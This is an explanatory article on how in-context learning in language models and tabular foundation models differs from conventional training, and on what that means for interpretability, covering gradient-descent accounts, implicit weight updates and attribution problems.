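# How in-context learning differs from conventional machine learning, and what that means for interpreting models

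## Learning from training data and learning from a prompt

In machine learning, a program learns to perform a task from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. Conventionally, a training procedure sets a model's parameters, which are numbers also called weights, to fit a fixed set of examples, and people use the model afterwards. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also learn a task after training has ended, from material in a user's prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

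The difference matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain why a model produced a given output. Researchers developed much of its toolkit for conventional learning, and many of the tools assume that there is a definite training set, that the order of the examples doesn't matter, and that the parameters hold whatever the model learned. All of these assumptions become doubtful when a model learns from a prompt.

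### One task, two learners

Four labelled reviews and one unlabelled review are enough to illustrate both kinds of learning in sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a review is favourable.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The cast is superb | positive |
| Flat jokes and a dull plot | negative |
| Warm, funny and well paced | positive |
| Two hours of my life wasted | negative |
| I laughed from start to finish | ? |

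A conventional classifier can be as simple as logistic regression on word counts. A program turns each review into a vector $x$ with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The model has one weight for each word, collected in a vector $w$, plus a constant $b$, and it computes

$$p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

Training can start with every weight at zero. For each labelled review, the procedure computes a loss $L$, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. It then moves the weights a small step, scaled by $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$. After enough passes through the reviews, "superb" has a positive weight and "dull" a negative one. The developer could then delete the reviews, because prediction needs only the weights.

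If the classifier trained on only these four reviews, it would fail on the fifth, which shares no words with them. The weight for "laughed" would still be zero, and the output would be close to an even guess, so real classifiers of this kind train on thousands of reviews.

A language model receives the same five lines as one piece of text. Each line has the form "Review: … Sentiment: …", and the last line stops after "Sentiment:". The four labelled reviews are the demonstrations and the fifth is the query. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes for each token along the way are called activations, or hidden states, and they differ from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same. One run from text to prediction is called a forward pass.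 GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 175 billion weights in 96 layers and used a vector of 12,288 numbers for each token.

Most language models are transformers, an architecture whose layers combine two operations. One transforms each token's vector by itself. The other, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel. From every token's vector a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The query vector is unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt; the field uses the word twice.) For the token at position $t$, the head then gives each position $j$ up to $t$ an attention weight

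$$a_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{t,j} v_j$. The softmax makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to one, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k$. Despite their name, attention weights are activations. Training fixed the matrices that produce $q$, $k$ and $v$, but how much the final colon draws on the word "positive" in the first line depends on the prompt.

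At the last layer, the vector at the final colon can carry information from all four demonstrations. The model converts this vector into a probability for each possible next token, and if "positive" is the most probable, that is the answer. None of this changes the model's weights, so the next user can have the same model sort the same reviews by film genre.

The fifth review still shares no word with the demonstrations, yet a capable language model labels it easily. The model learned what it needs for "laughed" during pretraining, when an ordinary training procedure fitted its weights by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. A Stanford AI Lab post on GPT-3-era models lists what the model has to infer from the demonstrations instead: what kind of text comes in, which answers are possible, how inputs map to answers, and the format.

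### Narrow and broad definitions

The GPT-3 paper gave in-context learning its name, though an earlier language model had already attempted it. Brown and colleagues described pretraining as an outer loop in which a model acquires a broad set of skills. They used "in-context learning" for the inner loop, which takes place within the forward pass on a single sequence.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt included as many demonstrations as fitted into the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot prompts and 71.2% with few-shot prompts. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which continues training on thousands to hundreds of thousands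 of labelled examples and, unlike prompting, changes the weights. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch while it processes a prompt or recognises patterns from its training.

Theoretical work mostly uses a narrow definition of in-context learning. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), a prompt is a sequence $(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}})$ in which $y_i = h(x_i)$ for some unknown function $h$, and the model must predict $h(x_{\text{query}})$. The sentiment prompt fits this definition, with $h$ as the rule that assigns labels to reviews. According to the paper, this looks the same from the outside as a standard learning algorithm, which takes in a dataset and outputs predictions.

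Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that learning from input-output pairs is only a small part of in-context learning. By their definition, some kind of in-context learning occurs whenever earlier parts of a sequence help predict later ones. Formally, the best possible predictor that has the whole history $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ must achieve a lower expected loss than the best one that has only the current observation $o_t$ and the time $t$. Instructions, explanations added after the answers, a list of problems without solutions, and a prefix stating that a masterful French translator is about to translate the phrase all count. So does working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", since the answer depends on earlier words.

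*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses "in-context learning" even more broadly, for any adaptation to a given context, and concludes that pretraining is itself in-context learning with the entire pretraining dataset as the context. That position is coherent, but it removes the contrast with conventional training, so it is little help to someone who wants to know which explanation tools still work. The choice between the other two definitions depends on the task. A method that scores demonstrations requires the narrower one, because it needs separate units to score, which a role prompt doesn't provide. Someone auditing what a deployed model picks up from a long document needs the broader one.

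### Tabular foundation models

Tables are a cleaner test case than language, because words carry meaning from pretraining. A tabular foundation model is a network that predicts a missing column in a table it was not trained on, using the labelled rows as context. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the standard workflow, in which practitioners train a separate model for every new dataset. They choose a model family, optimise its parameters on the labelled rows, tune the settings and evaluate the result. A tabular foundation model conditions on the labelled rows instead, without fitting its parameters to them.

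The best-known example is TabPFN. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on around 100 million synthetic datasets. They hid some of the labels in each dataset and trained the network to predict them from the remaining rows. Given a real table, the trained network takes in labelled and unlabelled rows together and performs "training and prediction" in one forward pass. Its output approximates the Bayesian prediction $p(y_{\text{test}} \mid X_{\text{test}}, X_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}})$, with the synthetic datasets serving as the prior. In classification tests on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest baselines tuned for four hours.

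A later version shows attention at its most legible. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), from the company that develops the model, describes a network that compresses each row into a single vector and then lets test rows attend to training rows. For classification, the last step is a weighted vote:

$$p = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n^{(h)} \, y_n$$

Here $y_n$ is the label of training row $n$, written as a vector with a one in the place of its class, $\alpha_n^{(h)}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to that row, and $H$ is the number of heads. The weight $\alpha_n$ in the final vote reflects only part of row $n$'s influence, because the training rows have attended to one another in earlier layers and the vector for each row already contains information from the others.

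*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that skipping the fitting step moves the computation to prediction time. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of rows in the context. Engineers reduce this work by saving the activations of the training rows and reusing them for each new query. Prior Labs puts the saved state at about 7 gigabytes for a million rows, and this state begins to resemble a fitted model.

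Researchers still disagree about how good tabular foundation models are. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that they frequently rival or surpass methods based on decision trees, long the default for tables, while another paper is titled *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. For interpretability, their ranking matters less than the fact that the examples are separate and labelled and the weights do not change.

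Some conventional learners come close to this set-up. In *Supervised learning pays attention*, Craig and Tibshirani (2025) still fit a model's parameters, but they fit a new set for every test point. They use a random forest to measure how similar each training row is to the test point, turn the similarities into attention weights with a softmax, and fit a lasso (a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero) to the reweighted rows. They then blend the result with an ordinary lasso. The blend beat the ordinary lasso alone on 11 of 12 public datasets.

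### What interpretability asks, and what a prompt changes

Interpretability researchers ask which examples mattered, which parts of the input mattered, and what computation ran. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the corresponding tasks data attribution, feature attribution and component attribution. For the conventional sentiment classifier, these tasks are separate. To find out whether "The cast is superb" mattered, a researcher removes it from the training set, retrains the model, and compares the predictions. The difference is called the leave-one-out effect. To find out whether the word "laughed" mattered, the researcher deletes it from the fifth review without changing the model. To study the computation, the researcher disables a component, such as a neuron, and records what happens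 to the output, a procedure called ablation.

In a prompt, data attribution and feature attribution overlap. "The cast is superb" is both a training example and part of the input, so deleting it to see how the output changes does both at once, without retraining. This is an advantage for a prompt of four reviews, but *DETAIL* (Zhou et al., 2024), which proposed an attribution method for demonstrations, gives four reasons why existing methods do not carry over. The uncertain extent of the training set is a fifth difference.

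- People often use in-context learning in real time, on very large models. Many attribution methods compute gradients or run the model many times over, which is slow and expensive at that scale.
- The same demonstrations in a different order can give markedly different performance. Conventional attribution methods do not explicitly take the order of training examples into account.
- A demonstration usually spans many tokens. Methods that score single tokens miss what the demonstration contributes as a whole.
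- In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. Influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a prediction would change if one training example had more weight, work through the effect of that example on the fitted parameters, and a demonstration has no such effect.
- The four reviews look like the training set, but the model's grasp of "laughed" came from pretraining. An instruction or the layout of the prompt may also help to fix the task, and neither is an example in the usual sense.

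Tabular models do not share all of these differences, which helps to separate them. Hollmann and colleagues designed TabPFN's architecture to be invariant to the order of the rows, and TabPFN-3 represents each row as one vector by the time rows attend to one another. In-context learning can therefore exist without the problems of order and many-token demonstrations, which come from language models and text. Tabular models still have fixed weights, and measuring the effect of individual examples still takes extra computation. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) note in *TICDA* that measuring the leave-one-out effect of every row in a context of $n$ rows takes $n$ further forward passes, each over the remaining $n-1$ rows.

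## Fixed weights: where the learned task is held

After a language model processes the four labelled reviews, its weights are the same as before, so anything it learned from them is in its activations. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only through the keys and values that the model computes from their hidden states at each layer. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In GPT-3, the keys and values for one token come to about 2.4 million numbers across the 96 layers, and a full window of 2,048 tokens fills the cache with about 4.8 billion. Once the software clears the cache and the prompt is gone, the model retains nothing it learned from the reviews.

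The context never changes the weights of the feedforward layers, which transform each token's vector separately and which Behrouz and colleagues treat as the model's long-term memory. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. A later prompt has to include any information from this one that the model still needs.

### What an investigator loses and gains

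After conventional training, researchers can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see which layers changed. They can also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, to find out when an ability appeared. Neither method can show how a model learns a task from a prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the weights.

The whole learning episode consists of a text and a forward pass. A researcher can run it again and get the same result, apart from small numerical differences, because it involves no random initialization or data shuffling. The researcher can also flip the label of one review, delete another review, or overwrite a hidden state halfway through the network, and seeing the effect takes one more forward pass.

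In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the end of the second review are the same whether or not two more follow. The activations from one forward pass therefore record the model's state after each demonstration, and can partly substitute for checkpoints. They are harder to interpret than a difference between two sets of weights, because they also encode the wording of the reviews, the layout of the prompt and everything else the model computes about the text.

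### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

One proposal is that the activations contain a small model of their own, which the forward pass trains on the demonstrations. Two groups worked this out in 2022 for linear regression: von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, and Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*

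Suppose the task is to fit $y = wx$ to some demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, starting from $w = 0$. The squared-error loss and its gradient at zero are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw}\Big|_{w=0} = -\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is then

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_q = \sum_i (\eta\, y_i)\,(x_i\, x_q).$$

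Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax. It returns $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$, the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query vector. If the attention head's weights turn each demonstration into a key $k_i = x_i$ and a value $v_i = \eta y_i$, and turn the query into $q = x_q$, this sum equals the prediction above. The head then outputs the prediction of a trained regression model without computing $w_1$ explicitly. With several input features, $x_i x_q$ becomes a dot product and the same argument holds.

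With the demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the query 3 and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives $w_1 = 0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1$, so the prediction is 3. Both demonstrations fit $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6, and one step gets halfway there. At $w = 1$ the gradient is $(1-2) \times 1 + (2-4) \times 2 = -5$, so a second step raises $w$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

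A second attention layer can carry out the second step, although the network has nowhere to store $w$. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer instead changes the data by subtracting from every label the part that the regression model already predicts. The next layer does the same to what remains.

| Demonstration | Key × query | Label in layer 1 | Added to the prediction | Label left for layer 2 | Added to the prediction |
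|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 3.0 | | 1.5 |

(Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the demonstrations instead of summing it, so the step size of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 in their notation.)

Each layer computes a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so the answers are still 3 and 4.5 if the user puts $(2, 4)$ before $(1, 2)$. Real language models do react to order, and critics later used this as evidence against the account. The construction of Akyürek and colleagues can depend on order, because it takes a gradient step on one demonstration at a time. Order would still make no difference with the two demonstrations above, since both lie on the same line. But if the second demonstration were $(2, 5)$, the original order would give a prediction of 3.36, and the reverse order would give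 3.30.

### What trained regression models compute

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on randomly generated regression tasks, each with ten input features and ten demonstrations. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, the trained weight matrices also matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, proving that such a layer cannot do better than one step of gradient descent.

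The match with gradient descent is looser for networks closer to real transformers. Networks with two and five layers of linear attention outperformed two and five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was worse with softmax attention. Most of these experiments also packed each input and its label into a single token, unlike in ordinary text. When the input and label arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step, apparently because its first layer copied each label next to its input.

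Akyürek and colleagues trained a more standard transformer, with 16 layers and softmax attention, on problems with eight input features. Its predictions were closest to those of ordinary least squares, the exact solution to the regression problem, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01. One step of gradient descent, one pass of stochastic gradient descent and nearest-neighbour methods were all worse matches. The best match changed with depth. A one-layer model came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and models with eight or more layers matched least squares. When the labels were noisy, the large model behaved like Bayes-optimal ridge regression.

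A trained transformer can implement some regression algorithm, and gradient descent is one of several candidates. Predictions alone cannot show which algorithm it uses, because a long run of gradient descent from zero also reaches the least-squares solution. Akyürek and colleagues therefore froze a trained model and trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from its hidden states: the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels ($\sum_i y_i x_i$ in the formula above) and the least-squares weights. The probes recovered the weighted sum from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. Probes were worse at recovering the weighted sum from a control model, which had nothing to learn from the prompt because its task never changed.

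A successful probe shows that a quantity can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probes also needed a nonlinear layer to work well, whereas the theoretical construction stores the weights in plain form. Even so, the probes give the most direct evidence of where these models hold the learned task. The regression weights that a statistician would look for among a model's parameters are in its hidden states, and their values change with each prompt.

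### The prompt as a weight update

The regression results concern networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that covers any transformer block. In such a block, the output of attention goes into a feedforward network, which starts by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Write $A(x)$ for the attention output at the query token $x$ without any context, and $A(C, x)$ for the output with context $C$. Leaving aside the connections that let a vector bypass a layer, the block produces exactly the same output if someone deletes the context and replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where

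$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ confirms this, because the denominator cancels and leaves $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, so $(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x)$. The update has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any update that satisfies this equation. The same formula works for part of a context, such as a single demonstration. For blocks with bypass connections, which almost all transformers have, Dherin and colleagues also update a vector of constants.

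The regression example shows what such an update can contain. Let the attention output be a pair made up of the input and the prediction so far. Without demonstrations the pair for query 3 is $(3, 0)$, and with them it is $(3, 3)$. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

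The one non-zero entry is 1, the value of $w$ after one gradient step. A query of 5 would give the same matrix because there is only one input feature. With several features, $\Delta W$ contains only the part of the learned weights that points in the direction of the query, so it changes from query to query. Dherin and colleagues note that, in general, no single fixed update can reproduce the context's effect exactly.

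The theorem is a weaker claim about mechanism than it appears to be. The hardware never computes $\Delta W$, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit". The equivalence also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, and it still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. A model that learns nothing useful from its prompt still has such an update, so the existence of $\Delta W$ is not evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the token-by-token sequence of updates as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, because any sequence of additive updates can be written that way with a suitable loss for each step.

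In one experiment, they compared the implicit updates in a transformer trained on linear regression with the updates from fine-tuning its feedforward weights on the same examples. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. They also tried to compress a context into one fixed update by fitting that update to up to 100 queries. In a one-layer regression model, the fixed update became more accurate on new queries as the number of fitted queries grew. Neither experiment used a language model trained on text.

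The formula expresses the effect of a prompt, or of one demonstration, as a difference in weights, so investigators can study it with tools for comparing weights even though the network's actual weights stay fixed. The result applies to one query token at a time, and it describes how the context changed the output but not the steps by which the network made that change.

### Do pretrained language models do this?

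Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separated two claims that researchers had often conflated. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning amount to gradient descent, which the constructions prove. The second is that models pretrained on ordinary text have such weights. Dai and colleagues had argued for a version of the second claim in 2023, in which a prompt has much the same effect as fine-tuning the language model on the demonstrations.

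Some of Shen and colleagues' objections are stronger than others. They calculate that in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and they find that LLaMa's matrices are far less sparse. But as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so a model could perform the same computation with denser matrices. Shen and colleagues also observe that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations, and a fixed weight cannot change with that number as the prompt grows.

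Sensitivity to the order of the examples is a better test of whether in-context learning matches gradient descent. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much the output probabilities varied. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on the full set of examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that taking the examples one after another easily fixes this. Shen and colleagues had also tested two standard optimisers that are sensitive to order, and the prompted model still varied considerably more. Their result rules out a close match with ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small regression model inside the network, because nobody knows which parameters such a model would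 involve. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, which also failed to match, and they say that searching every possible subset of parameters is infeasible.

Deutch and colleagues re-examined the measurements behind Dai and colleagues' claim. The main one is the cosine similarity, at each layer, between the change that demonstrations cause in the last token's attention output and the change that fine-tuning on the same demonstrations causes. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.) The original version rescaled the vectors before subtracting them, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. They removed the rescaling and added a baseline that the original work lacked, a transformer with random weights, which cannot learn in context.

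| Similarity of attention-output changes | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

On four of the five text-classification datasets, the untrained model scored at least as high as the pretrained one. Since the similarity appears without any in-context learning, it cannot explain in-context learning. The pretrained model did better on a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores. It scored clearly higher on SST5 and Subj, slightly higher on SST2, and about the same on the other two datasets.

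Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the claim. Fine-tuning changes a layer using gradients from the layers above it. In a forward pass, information travels only upwards, so a layer's response to the demonstrations cannot depend on what the layers above will do with it. Deutch and colleagues built a version of gradient descent that respects this constraint by making each layer predict the next token on its own. Over six datasets, it raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. These similarities are all low, and they say they could not rule out side effects such as larger updates.

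The strong claim, that prompting works like fine-tuning the model itself, therefore has little support. The weaker claim, about a small model held in the activations, has good evidence in transformers trained on regression but remains open for language models. Theorists continue to extend it. For example, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a form of gradient descent for classification with softmax attention. The experiments on language models used LLaMa-7B, the GPT family and a model with 1.3 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

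### Shifted prompts

If a transformer has learned a general procedure for regression, it should also work on demonstrations that differ from those in its training. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by widening the range of the inputs. The error of their single trained layer rose quickly, and that of gradient descent with the same step size rose with it.

The earlier example shows why. If we double its inputs and outputs, the demonstrations become $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$. The rule is still $y = 2x$, but the first step now takes $w$ to $0.1 \times (8 + 32) = 4$, and the prediction for 3 is 12 instead of 6. The next step takes $w$ back to 0, and it keeps alternating between 0 and 4 after that. The step size of 0.1, which suits the original inputs, is too large for these. Someone running gradient descent by hand would lower it, but the trained layer's step size is built into its weights.

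*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that a trained linear-attention layer tolerates several kinds of change in the prompt but fails when the distribution of the inputs changes. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this failure in the linear layer, though larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in the paper's experiments.

These failures support the gradient-descent account of the small models, since the trained layer makes the mistakes that the account predicts. They also show that the learned algorithm is not fully general, because it includes a setting tuned to the training distribution. An explanation checked only on familiar prompts may therefore be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

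### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Shen and colleagues tested whether LLaMa-7B performs the same when it gets examples through its prompt as when it is fine-tuned on them. They used one to eight demonstrations, with 200 passes over the examples for fine-tuning. Prompting was more accurate in most settings and improved faster as they added demonstrations. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model's accuracy was 42% on AGNews, 39% on CB, 49% on SST-2 and 36% on RTE. With 512 examples it reached 69%, 72%, 75% and 65%, roughly what prompting achieved with a handful. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, which is unsurprising after 200 passes over eight examples. The comparison is informative about fine-tuning as people practise it, but it is a poor test of the theoretical accounts, which involve only one or two small training steps.

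An earlier experiment, reported by Chan and colleagues in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), examined how models generalise rather than how well. It used objects with two features, only one of which determined the label. Suppose red circles and red squares belong to class 0, blue circles belong to class 1, and the model has never seen a blue square. A learner that has found the simplest rule, that colour determines the class, puts the blue square in class 1. A learner that compares it with stored examples has no clear answer, because the blue square shares its colour with a member of class 1 and its shape with a member of class 0. Small transformers trained on controlled data mostly followed rules when using information in their weights, and mostly relied on similar examples when using information in the context. In language models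 pretrained on text, however, in-context learning was substantially rule-based, and more so in larger models.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on learning facts. They wrote datasets of invented facts, replacing ordinary words with nonsense words in some, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. They then either fine-tuned a Gemini model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, and asked questions that required a further inference. Some questions reversed a relation. For example, a model that has learned that one thing is more dangerous than another should also know that the second is less dangerous than the first. On an existing set of statements about fictional celebrities, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the statements were in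 its prompt, but fine-tuning on them did not generalize to the reversed form. In-context learning also did better on several other kinds of inference, with some exceptions. Fine-tuning could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

Part of this advantage arises because the model can attend to both names when it answers if the statements are in the prompt, whereas after fine-tuning it has to retrieve one name from its weights given the other. Lampinen and colleagues used this difference to make the fine-tuned model generalise better, by having the model draw inferences from the facts in context and adding those inferences to the training data.

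The direction of the difference depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so the results do not establish a general law. They do show that researchers cannot reliably find out what a model learned from a prompt by fine-tuning a copy on the same text and studying how its weights changed. The copy may answer new questions differently from the prompted model, so an explanation of one need not hold for the other.

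### Other learners with fixed or changing weights

Learning without changing any parameters is much older than language models. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and answers a query with the label of the most similar one, or with the average label of several similar ones. Given the demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the query 3, the nearest input is 2, so the answer is 4. Kernel smoothing instead averages all the labels, giving more weight to examples more similar to the query.

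A single softmax attention head that uses the labels as its values also returns a weighted average of them, so with these demonstrations its answer would lie between 2 and 4, whatever the query. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) bases its account of language models on this kind of similarity-weighted prediction. Behrouz and colleagues likewise describe a transformer's in-context learning as non-parametric, the statistical term for methods that work from the stored data instead of a fixed set of fitted parameters.

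Fixed weights therefore don't make in-context learning hard to interpret. A nearest-neighbour prediction can be explained by listing the examples it used and how much each one counted. A transformer also stores its examples, but it measures similarity using representations learned in pretraining and recombines the examples over many layers before it answers. This can make it behave very differently from a nearest-neighbour method. In the regression experiments, the large model that Akyürek and colleagues trained agreed closely with least squares, which can extrapolate to 6 in the example, and much less with nearest neighbours.

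Some newer systems change their weights while people use them. In test-time training, the software takes gradient steps on material from the current input before the model answers. In the regression example, this would change a stored weight from 0 to 1, and the model would still answer 3 to the query if both demonstrations were then deleted. Behrouz and colleagues propose a model called Hope, which learns a rule for modifying itself and updates different parts of its memory at different rates. In a standard transformer, by contrast, attention responds to every token and the feedforward weights never change after training.

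When a model's weights change during use, an investigator can compare the weights from before and after, as with conventional training, provided the operator saved them. Test-time training often starts from the original weights for each new task and discards the changes afterwards, so the updated weights are lost just as the contents of a cleared cache are. If the changes persist, the prompt alone is not enough to reproduce the model's answer, which also depends on the inputs it processed earlier.

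## What counts as the training set

A conventional classifier's training set is whatever the developer gave to the training procedure. If the classifier labels "I laughed from start to finish" as positive, the data that caused this prediction are somewhere in that finite list of examples. With a prompted language model, which data caused a prediction depends on which text the investigator chooses to vary and which to hold fixed.

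### The candidates

The four labelled reviews are the obvious choice because they look like training examples, but treating them as the training set can lead to an odd conclusion. Suppose the investigator deletes them one at a time and then all together, and the model still judges the new review positive every time. It would follow that no data caused the prediction, even though the model learned everything it knows from text. The demonstrations may still have determined the wording. Without them, the model might have written "great" or "five stars".

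If the whole prompt counts as the training set, the set also includes the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:", any instruction, and the names of the labels. A conventional classifier such as logistic regression gives the same predictions whether the developer calls the classes "positive" and "negative" or 1 and 0, but in a prompt the names help define the task. If the user relabels the same reviews "comedy" and "drama", a capable model may well label the fifth review "comedy". The words "positive" and "negative" are therefore part of what causes the model's original answer.

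Neither choice includes the pretraining corpus, from which the model learned to connect laughing with praise. If the corpus counts as the training set, the prediction came from an unknown number of film reviews, blog posts and conversations.

The corpus and the prompt can also conflict. In one test in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), the prompt contained a statement that an invented person, Cxx1h, lives in an invented city, Kjheergg, followed by a question about where Cxx1h lives. The base model answered Kjheergg, but the fine-tuned model answered Kxxh, which does not appear in the prompt and so must have come from its weights. With some other names, the fine-tuned model did follow the prompt.

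Long sessions add text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. If the user pastes in fifty more reviews one by one, each of the model's answers stays in the context, in much the same format as the original demonstrations. A mistaken "negative" for the fifth review can act as another demonstration when the model labels the sixth. If the model can search the web, a page of reviews with star ratings becomes evidence too. Behrouz and colleagues' broad definition includes all of this.

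In such a session, an investigator can delete a demonstration in two ways. One is to leave the model's later answers and search results as they were, which isolates the demonstration's direct effect on the final answer. The other is to rerun the session without the demonstration, so that the later answers and searches change too. The investigator may find different causes for the same prediction depending on which method they use.

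### Random labels

Experiments with wrong labels give some idea of how much the pairing of reviews and labels matters compared with everything else. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced every label in the prompt with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 demonstrations. (The paper counts twelve models because it used two methods of getting an answer from each.)

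A conventional classifier trained on random labels would learn nothing useful. In these experiments, giving the demonstrations random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels still clearly outperformed no demonstrations in most cases.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations to see which ones helped. Replacing the input texts with sentences from an unrelated news corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label, but had almost no effect under the alternative "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the input text most probable. Demonstrations that gave only the inputs or only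 the labels were no better than none.

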